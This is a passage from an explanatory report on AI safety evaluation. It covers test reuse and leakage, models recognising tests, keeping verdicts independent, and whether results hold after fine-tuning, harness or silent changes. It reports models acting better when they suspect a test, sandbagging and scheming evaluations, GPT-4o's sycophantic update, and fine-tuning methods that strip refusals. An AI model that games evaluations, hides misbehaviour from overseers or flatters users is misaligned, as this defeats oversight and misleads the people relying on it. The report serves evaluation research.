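With 10,000 items and 100 versions, the first formula gives √(4.6 / 10,000), or about 2 percentage points. The second gives √(100 / 10,000), or 10 points. A model that appears to refuse 95% of dangerous requests might really refuse 93% in the first case and 85% in the second. These figures are rough because both formulas leave out constant factors.

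The same formulas give the test size needed to keep the error near 2 points. For 100 versions, developers would need about 11,500 items if they fixed the versions in advance and 250,000 if they didn't. For 200 versions, they would need about 13,000 and 500,000.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows where the second formula comes from. A contestant in a machine-learning competition answers yes-or-no questions and sees only a total score. She submits many sets of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. Each of these agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so she combines them by taking the majority answer to each question.

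On a test of 10,000 questions, 100 sets of guesses would raise her score by about 2 points and 1,000 sets by about 7. The best single set out of 1,000 would score only about 1.6 points above 50%. She would still score 50% on new questions, because she knows nothing about the subject. The formula gives roughly 10 points for 100 submissions, much more than this attack gains, but both grow with the square root of *k*.

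### Why the worst case is rare

Developers don't usually behave like this contestant, and most studies have found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image-recognition tests that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, drops that could be mistaken for severe overfitting.

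Scores fell less for the better models, which tended to be newer. On the first test, the best model's score fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The models' ranking hardly changed. If reuse had caused the drops, scores should have fallen most for the newer models, because their developers had had more time to adapt to the test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

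*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little overfitting in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited as a source of clear evidence for it. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test and uses a hidden part for the final ranking. The paper compared the two scores and found that, even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with 90 public test items and another with about 4,000 items from seven people. A safety test with 1,000 prompts may also be prone to overfitting if they are all rewordings of 20 requests.

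Part of the explanation is that developers tend to try similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Trying a hundred similar models is less likely to produce a high score by luck than trying a hundred very different ones. The number of possible answers may also matter, since *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. Many safety tests only record whether the model complied or refused, so they would get less of this protection.

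In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models and, against usual practice, used the test to choose training settings, such as how fast a model learns. This inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between training runs. The models' rankings barely changed. They suggest that researchers should feel free to tune on the test as long as they disclose it.

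That advice is less suitable for safety decisions, which often depend on a threshold rather than a ranking. If reuse adds 2 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but a model that really refuses 96% of dangerous requests will pass a 97% threshold. Attackers also look for the requests that still work, so a small average error may matter less than a type of failure the test never included.

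### When developers see the questions

All these results concern developers who learn only a score. In formative safety testing, developers usually read the prompts the model failed, because a score alone doesn't tell them what to fix. This gives them far more information about the test than the contestant had.

Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test items, and those models scored 100% on the image tests and at least 98.9% on the language tests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found a similar contrast with AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents could reuse a test heavily without much overfitting when they received limited feedback, but giving them access to the test data could make them overfit.

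Test items can also get into training data by accident or without the developer admitting it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96.3% of the problems in a coding test together with their official solutions, and also copied a misspelling of "example". Across 20 tests, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6 when every leaked item was counted as wrong, which moved it from first to last among the four. This adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but two of the other models lost less than 2 points under it.

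A later stage of training can also leave traces. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that a hidden grading program checked, although the task didn't mention them. When the model worked on tasks normally, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in its output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

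These tests measure ability, so leaks make the models look better. A leaked test of weapons knowledge would make a model look more dangerous, but training the model to refuse the tested questions would make it look safer. Reviewers therefore need to know how a developer used a test before they can say whether the result is likely to overstate or understate the danger.

### Separate tests for development and assurance

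Google DeepMind's remedy is to use different tests for development and assurance. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for its Gemini models. Developers may run development evaluations regularly to compare each checkpoint with earlier ones and with similar models. Assurance evaluations cover critical safety categories, and the development team does not have access to their prompts.

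Google's documentation for Gemini adds that a group outside the development team runs the assurance tests. Developers receive high-level findings but not the prompts. For example, they might learn that the model gives too much information about self-harm in long conversations. They would then have to write their own examples, which makes it harder to fix only the tested cases.

Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for the separation. Test items can get into the training data (contamination), and a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). Keeping prompts secret works well against contamination but less well against Goodhart's law, because developers can infer from even a high-level finding what the next test will probably measure.

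Blum and Hardt's proof shows why it helps to say less. Suppose developers test five versions in turn on 10,000 prompts they never see. If they hear only "pass" or "fail" each time, each result can send them in only two directions. At most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different versions could ever reach the test, so statistically it is as if they had fixed 31 versions in advance. An exact score can take 10,001 values, which allows about 10¹⁶ versions. The standard formula then gives these margins of error at 95% confidence:

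| What developers learn after each test | Versions that could reach the test | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they test only one version | 1 | 1.4 points |
| Pass or fail | 31 | 1.9 points |
| The exact score | About 10¹⁶ | 4.5 points |
| The failed prompts | No useful limit | No guarantee |

These guarantees are upper limits, so the actual error will usually be smaller. They depend on the prompts staying secret, which is harder to ensure when an outside evaluator has to send them to a model on the developer's servers.

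Other methods limit what people learn from a test. Dwork and colleagues add random noise to the results that analysts see. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method in which analysts can reach the held-out data only through a program that restricts what it reveals. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method gives a contestant a new score only if it is clearly better than her previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. In a simulated attack on a test with 4,000 hidden answers, ordinary scoring greatly overstated the attacker's performance, but the Ladder was only slightly wrong.

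The Ladder would need changing for safety work because it doesn't show when results get worse, and developers need to know if a new checkpoint is much more dangerous than the last one. A company could give the full result to the people who decide on release and tell developers only which category got worse.

Secret tests also become less reliable with reuse, although more slowly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, letting developers use the old one for tuning. This would suit safety testing because old assurance prompts are still useful for finding out why a model failed, but somebody would have to keep writing new ones.

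### When the model recognises the test

Keeping prompts secret doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run focused on capabilities. A model can therefore get better at recognising tests even when nobody is training it to pass them.

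This matters if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 4.0%, and if it recognises 52%, they will measure 2.4%. The measured rate would roughly halve between the first case and the last, but the model would be just as likely to misbehave with a user when it doesn't suspect a test.

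The 52% comes from Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose. The rate was zero in the comparison runs. Because the rate depends heavily on the test, we can't treat 20.6% and 52% as points on the same trend.

Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, so they miss any suspicion that doesn't appear there. This measure can also become less reliable if developers train the model not to mention tests, because it may stop mentioning them but still recognise them.

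New prompts solve this problem only if they look less like tests. Evaluators could build them from real conversations, as OpenAI did for its tests of factual errors. They could also compare test results with monitoring data from ordinary use. If a model misbehaves more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, it may be recognising the tests.

### Who should give the final verdict?

When an outside evaluator helps with fixes, her prompts become weaker evidence for the later verdict because the developers have used them. Her judgement may also become less independent because, as Scriven argued, she is now partly a co-author. New prompts solve the problem of weaker evidence, but they don't make her more independent.

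| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One team advises and judges, using the same prompts | Cheap, and the team knows the model well | The team judges its own advice with a worn-out test |
| One team advises and judges, using new prompts | Can detect fixes that cover only the tested cases | The team still judges its own advice, and may miss the same things twice |
| Two teams from one organisation | The judges gave no advice | Both teams depend on the same employer and its relationship with the developer |
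| Two separate organisations | The judges have no stake in the advice or in the adviser's reputation | Costs most, and the second organisation has to learn about the model from the start |

Using one team with the same prompts is reasonable for checking progress during development, but not for deciding whether to release a model. For example, the drop in scheming between Apollo's two tests of Claude Opus 4 would be less reassuring if Anthropic had trained the model on Apollo's scenarios in between.

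Using two teams from one organisation may be a good compromise, since experienced evaluators are scarce and developers often give them only a few days. METR already keeps the work of its team at Anthropic confidential from its other researchers, so this separation seems practical. For a decision about the most dangerous capabilities, a second organisation is probably worth the extra cost.

Whoever gives the verdict should set aside some prompts before anyone advises the developers. Splitting the prompts makes both the advisory test and the final test less precise. If a team writes 1,000 prompts and seals 400 of them, the margin of error for one test of a finished model rises from 4.3 points to 6.8. But the team can calculate that margin, whereas a result from 1,000 prompts already used to advise developers could be wrong by an unknown amount.

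The adviser can still contribute to the verdict. She should tell the judges which repairs were difficult and which she doubts, but only after they have done their own testing, because otherwise they may look only where she has already looked. If she says that the model she helped to repair is now safe, someone else should check. The developer should take her very seriously if she says that it is still dangerous, because she is criticising a product that includes her own work.

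## Do safety results still hold after the model changes?

Even a recent test by a team that gave the developers no advice can go out of date, because it covers only one configuration of the model. Developers often keep training a model after the evaluation ends, and they change its instructions, tools and safeguards for as long as they sell it. For instance, the rate at which Claude Opus 4 schemed without strong urging roughly halved between Apollo's two tests. Whether an old result still holds depends on what has changed since and what the test measured.

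### Seven kinds of change

| What happens after the test | Results it can put out of date | Likely error in the old result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a later checkpoint | Capabilities and tendencies | Understates capability. Tendencies may be better or worse |
| The developer or a customer trains the model further | Refusals and tendencies, sometimes capabilities | Often overstates safety, unless the new training was for safety |
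| The developer rewrites the standing instructions | Tendencies and refusals | Could be in either direction |
| The model gets new tools, a better harness or more computing power per task | Capabilities, and the harm a mistake could do | Understates the danger |
| The developer changes filters or other safeguards | Resistance to jailbreaks and misuse | Overstates protection if the developer has loosened them, for example to reduce false alarms |
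| Somebody compresses the model to run it more cheaply | Capabilities, refusals and attempts to remove knowledge | Slightly overstates capability, and may overstate safety |
| The provider changes something without announcing it | Any of these | Unknown, and outsiders don't know that they need to check |

A finding that a model can do something usually holds for later versions. If a model breaks into a computer network during an evaluation, for example, later versions probably can too. A finding that a model can't do something is less durable, because a later checkpoint may succeed, or the same model may succeed with a better harness. Release decisions often rest on this less durable kind of finding. Findings about tendencies and safeguards can go out of date in either direction, since a later version may turn out safer or less safe than the one tested.

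Compressing a model can undo safety work, even though compression is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The usual method, quantisation, stores the model's numbers with less precision. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had been trained to forget, or "unlearn", certain news articles and books. With some unlearning methods, the models retained an average of 21% of the material at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits. The training had changed the models' numbers so little that rounding removed most of the change. An evaluator who tested only the full-precision model would have thought the knowledge was mostly gone.

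### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a small change spoiling a model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. For each update, staff often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them and evaluated the result.

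This time the adjustments included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Separate tests could miss this. Suppose the main signal holds sycophancy back with a strength of 8, and the three adjustments push towards it with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. Any one or two of the adjustments would be too weak to overcome the main signal, but all three together would overcome it.

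OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. The results of its standard behaviour tests generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, though some of the company's researchers were working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

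The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. While the new version was in use, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The A/B test measured something close to what the new signal had rewarded. A model trained partly to earn approval will probably earn it, so the good result gave OpenAI little evidence about whether the model had become too eager to please. The earlier safety tests didn't reveal the problem because they had never measured what the change affected, though their results about malicious users may have remained accurate.

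The main problems were a missing test and a decision to trust the numbers over the expert testers. Neither late testing nor a lack of outsiders seems to explain the failure. The expert testers, who were employees, tested the right version before release and noticed something. An outside team using the same standard tests would presumably have got the same good results, though it might have been harder to overrule.

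OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them well. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its release notes, it acknowledged, had said too little. An outside evaluator with an older result for GPT-4o would have had no particular reason to repeat the test that week.

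### Drift and further training

Researchers were worried about unannounced model changes by 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking each 100 sensitive questions it should have refused. GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2% and then 8%. GPT-4 had clearly become more cautious. GPT-3.5's increase was only six answers, so it could easily be due to chance.

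The best-known result from this work was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers seemed to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that merely switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no" would go from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero without losing any ability. A revised test that included numbers that weren't prime showed a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

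Further training can do more damage than this kind of drift. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training on an ordinary set of harmless instructions also raised the share, from about 6% to more than 30%, so a company could weaken a model's refusals even by training it on harmless data.

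Newer models have the same weakness. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked eight selected questions on other subjects, the retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The retrained model still refused most harmful requests, so a developer who repeated only the usual refusal tests could have missed the problem. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class.

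Microsoft researchers led by Mark Russinovich found in 2026 that training on a single prompt can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. In their method, GRP-Obliteration, they prompted a model to write a fake news article that could cause panic, then rewarded the answers that complied most fully. The method worked on 15 open models. In one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate of harmful requests across 44 categories rose from 13% to 93%.

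The Microsoft result means that a refusal rate measured before release is very weak evidence of how safe a model is if anyone can download and train it. Evaluators of such models should test what remains dangerous once the refusals are gone, as OpenAI tried to do before it released gpt-oss. The Microsoft result comes from a deliberate attack on fairly small models, so it doesn't show how often ordinary customers weaken a model by accident.

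### Detecting a silent change

Users can test statistically whether a model they reach over the internet has changed, even though they can't inspect it. They save a sample of its answers to fixed prompts and later collect another sample using the same prompts. A program measures the difference between the two samples, then combines all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups thousands of times, and measures the difference each time. If the difference between the original samples is larger than nearly all the differences between the random groups, the model or its settings have probably changed.

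Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. Using an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected about 77% of the deliberate changes they made, such as compression. They then tested 31 commercial services that offer Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of the models Meta had published.

A cheaper way to detect model changes uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) requested one word fragment at a time and tracked the average probabilities. They could detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but many providers don't report these probabilities.

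Both methods can show that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. They could flag a harmless change in the model's style, and they could miss a dangerous change that affects only a rare kind of request. The methods are useful mainly for deciding when to repeat a proper test.

Providers would benefit from this kind of monitoring too, because they sometimes change a model by mistake. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic later said its own evaluations hadn't captured the problems users were reporting.

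### Three attempts out of ten, then six

Detecting that a model has changed is much easier than measuring how much more dangerous it has become. Two UK AISI evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview show why. AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

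The institute later received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate seems to have doubled without a new model release.

The two checkpoints may differ, but these 20 attempts can't establish that. If both were equally likely to succeed, the nine successes would be scattered at random among the attempts. One checkpoint would then have at least three more successes than the other about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), and researchers usually want less than 5% before they rule out chance.

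The institute could also have missed a larger difference. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten attempts would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. The institute would need roughly 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Such a small test can't show that a model has stayed the same, either. If the newer checkpoint had also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A developer could truthfully report "no significant change" even if the true success rate had doubled.

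It would be better to ask the developer to show that the risk hasn't risen by more than a stated amount. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the old result. Ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points from a base of 30% would take about 260 attempts with each checkpoint. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so testing each checkpoint could take 26 billion tokens.

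Evaluators could probably make the comparison with fewer attempts if they compared the average number of steps completed, not just how often attempts succeed. This would distinguish an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 3. They could also run many shorter tasks, though these may miss weaknesses that appear only in long attacks.

Some of the institute's findings hold despite the small samples. The first checkpoint couldn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Even one success would show that the newer checkpoint can do this. The institute also reports that the newer checkpoint had stronger cyber results in general, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

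### One model, two harnesses

A developer can also change what a model can do without training it, by changing its harness (the software that runs around the model). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules AI agents have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and under it a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model doesn't lose the early parts.

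The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra got 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high", which is two settings lower. Comparing the harnesses at equal effort gives a fairer picture:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
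| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Under the Standard harness, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and replacing it with Astra raised the score by about 55 points. Changing only the harness raised Astra's score by 36 to 81 points in these rows, so the configuration mattered about as much as the model. Reasoning effort made a very large difference under one harness and hardly any under the other.

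GPT-5.6 Sol had benefited from similar changes. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize ran the later Astra tests itself and also found a large effect.

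Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress between models. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage made this comparison too.

Solving puzzle games isn't dangerous, but a harness that kept earlier work also made GPT-5.5 better at hacking. ARC Prize has good reason to use a common harness to compare companies, but a safety evaluator should also test the configuration customers will get and the strongest one an attacker could plausibly build.

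### When companies test again

No developer can repeat every test after every change, so each needs a rule for when to retest. Early company policies set numerical thresholds. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from better tools and further training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for retesting when effective compute doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

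These triggers have since become less frequent or less exact. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 kept the fourfold increase but extended the interval from three months to six. By November 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI was on version 2 of its framework and Google DeepMind was on version 3.0. OpenAI's new version dropped the doubling rule and covers every new frontier model, significant changes in how people can use an existing one, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind had also moved towards judging whether an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around periodic risk reports, such as those of February and August.

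The newer rules are probably better at identifying when a model needs retesting, because developers now get large improvements from reinforcement learning, better harnesses and longer reasoning, and effective compute doesn't measure some of these well. But a numerical threshold is easier to check. An outsider with the training records could tell whether a company had tested after each doubling of effective compute, whereas whether a model is "unexpectedly capable" depends on what the company expected and whether it checked the model's capabilities.

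### The European code on updated models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines several kinds of trigger. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

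Companies that sign the code agree to run quick tests throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, or what tools the model has. Worrying results should lead to deeper testing.

Before release, a company must also write a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. It must update the report if something materially undermines the justification. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per task, a serious incident, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before customers get the new version, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

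Each of a company's most capable models needs an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process.

To qualify as similarly safe, a model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise calls for, so an update can reach the public with less outside scrutiny because the developer's own quick tests found no important change.

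This makes the precision of those tests important. Suppose the only benchmark is a network attack that each model attempts ten times, the reference model succeeds 30% of the time, and the company checks only that the new model's score is no higher. An identical model would fail this check about 40% of the time by chance, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time would pass it about 12% of the time. Under the code, companies should allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide safety margin, but they decide how wide it is.

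### Leaving room for improvement

The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for capabilities that improve after the test, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and for safeguards that stop working. A company would then act before a model reaches a dangerous level.

Suppose a company decides it needs stronger protections once a model can complete a certain network attack in half of its attempts. The current checkpoint succeeds 30% of the time. If the company expects later training to add 10 percentage points and a better harness to add another 15, it should plan for 55%, plus a margin for measurement error, and introduce the protections now.

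A margin is most useful for changes the developer can't control or even observe, such as a customer's improved harness. The developer doesn't need to retest as long as improvements stay within the margin. But the cases above suggest it would sometimes have to be very large. The Mythos Preview checkpoints differed by 30 points in observed success rates, and Astra's two harnesses differed by at least 36 in every comparison above. With a margin that wide, a company would often have to treat a fairly weak model as dangerous.

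Margins also work less well for tendencies than for capabilities. Developers can forecast that capability will rise, but nobody has a trend line for sycophancy. OpenAI didn't expect the April update to make GPT-4o more sycophantic, so it had no obvious forecast to base a margin on.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical device regulators have tried another approach, in which the manufacturer says in advance what it will change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for devices that use AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

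The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

The maker of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals, and promise to release each version only if it still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a held-out test. The maker could then retrain the software as planned, but would probably have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

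The main advantage is that the manufacturer commits to a test and a passing score before it sees the results. OpenAI had no such commitment when it weighed good user ratings against its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The FDA also expects the impact assessment to consider how planned changes affect one another and their combined effect, which was the problem with the April update.

A general-purpose AI model is much harder to plan for than a device with one job, because its developer can't list everything people will use it for and may not know months ahead which training methods it will use. A plan that allowed "improvements to helpfulness" would be too broad to offer much protection. Narrower plans seem more practical. For changes to a safety filter, for instance, the developer could promise that the updated filter will let through no more than a certain share of known attacks.

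Someone would also have to approve the plan. The FDA can keep a device off the market, whereas no US regulator approves general-purpose models in this way. An outside evaluator could review the plan instead, but the developer could ignore the review unless it had agreed not to.

### What each rule would have caught

None of these rules was written for all three cases, and the European code didn't exist in April 2025. Applying them anyway shows how much the answer depends on the kind of change.

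| Rule | GPT-4o update | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Astra under another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest after a set increase in training compute | Almost certainly not, since such updates need little extra training | Only if training had grown enough between checkpoints | No, because the model had no extra training |
| Retest every three or six months | No, OpenAI withdrew it within days | Only if the date happened to fall then | Only if the date happened to fall then |
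| Retest when capability rises | No, because the change was in a tendency | Yes, if quick tests were precise enough to show it | Yes, if the rule covers tools and settings |
| European code: reassess before releasing a material change | Only if OpenAI had recognised the change as material to a risk it was assessing | Probably, if Anthropic meant to release it | Probably, if a product was about to adopt the new harness |
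| Changes approved in advance | Only if the plan required a test for sycophancy | Yes, if the plan set a limit on hacking ability | Yes, if the plan specified the harness |

The European code is the broadest because it mentions tendencies, tools and computing power as well as training. But the developer usually has to decide whether a change is material, and may need to test the model to do so. OpenAI, for example, expected its April update to be subtle. The code's quick tests are meant to solve this problem, but they would have helped with that update only if one of them had measured sycophancy. Sycophancy isn't among the four risks that every signatory must assess, although companies are also supposed to consider others, such as threats to public mental health.

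A fixed schedule is the crudest way to decide when to retest a model, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. Tests that are practical to run every day could catch slow drift or a mistake like Anthropic's infrastructure faults, but a full evaluation every six months would catch neither in time.

A developer could combine the rules by running a short, broad set of tests on every update, including tests of how the model treats ordinary users, and reserving the long evaluations for major checkpoints, new tools and updates that fail the short tests. Its expert testers should also be able to call for a long evaluation, even when the scores look good.

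Deciding that a change doesn't matter is the easiest step for developers to get wrong, and outsiders could check it. A developer could give an evaluator a dated log of every change to the model, its instructions and its safeguards, including the reason whenever it chose not to retest. The evaluator could repeat the full tests on a few randomly chosen updates, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Between those checks, it could run a weekly statistical comparison of the model's answers and ask for an explanation whenever they changed but the log listed no change.
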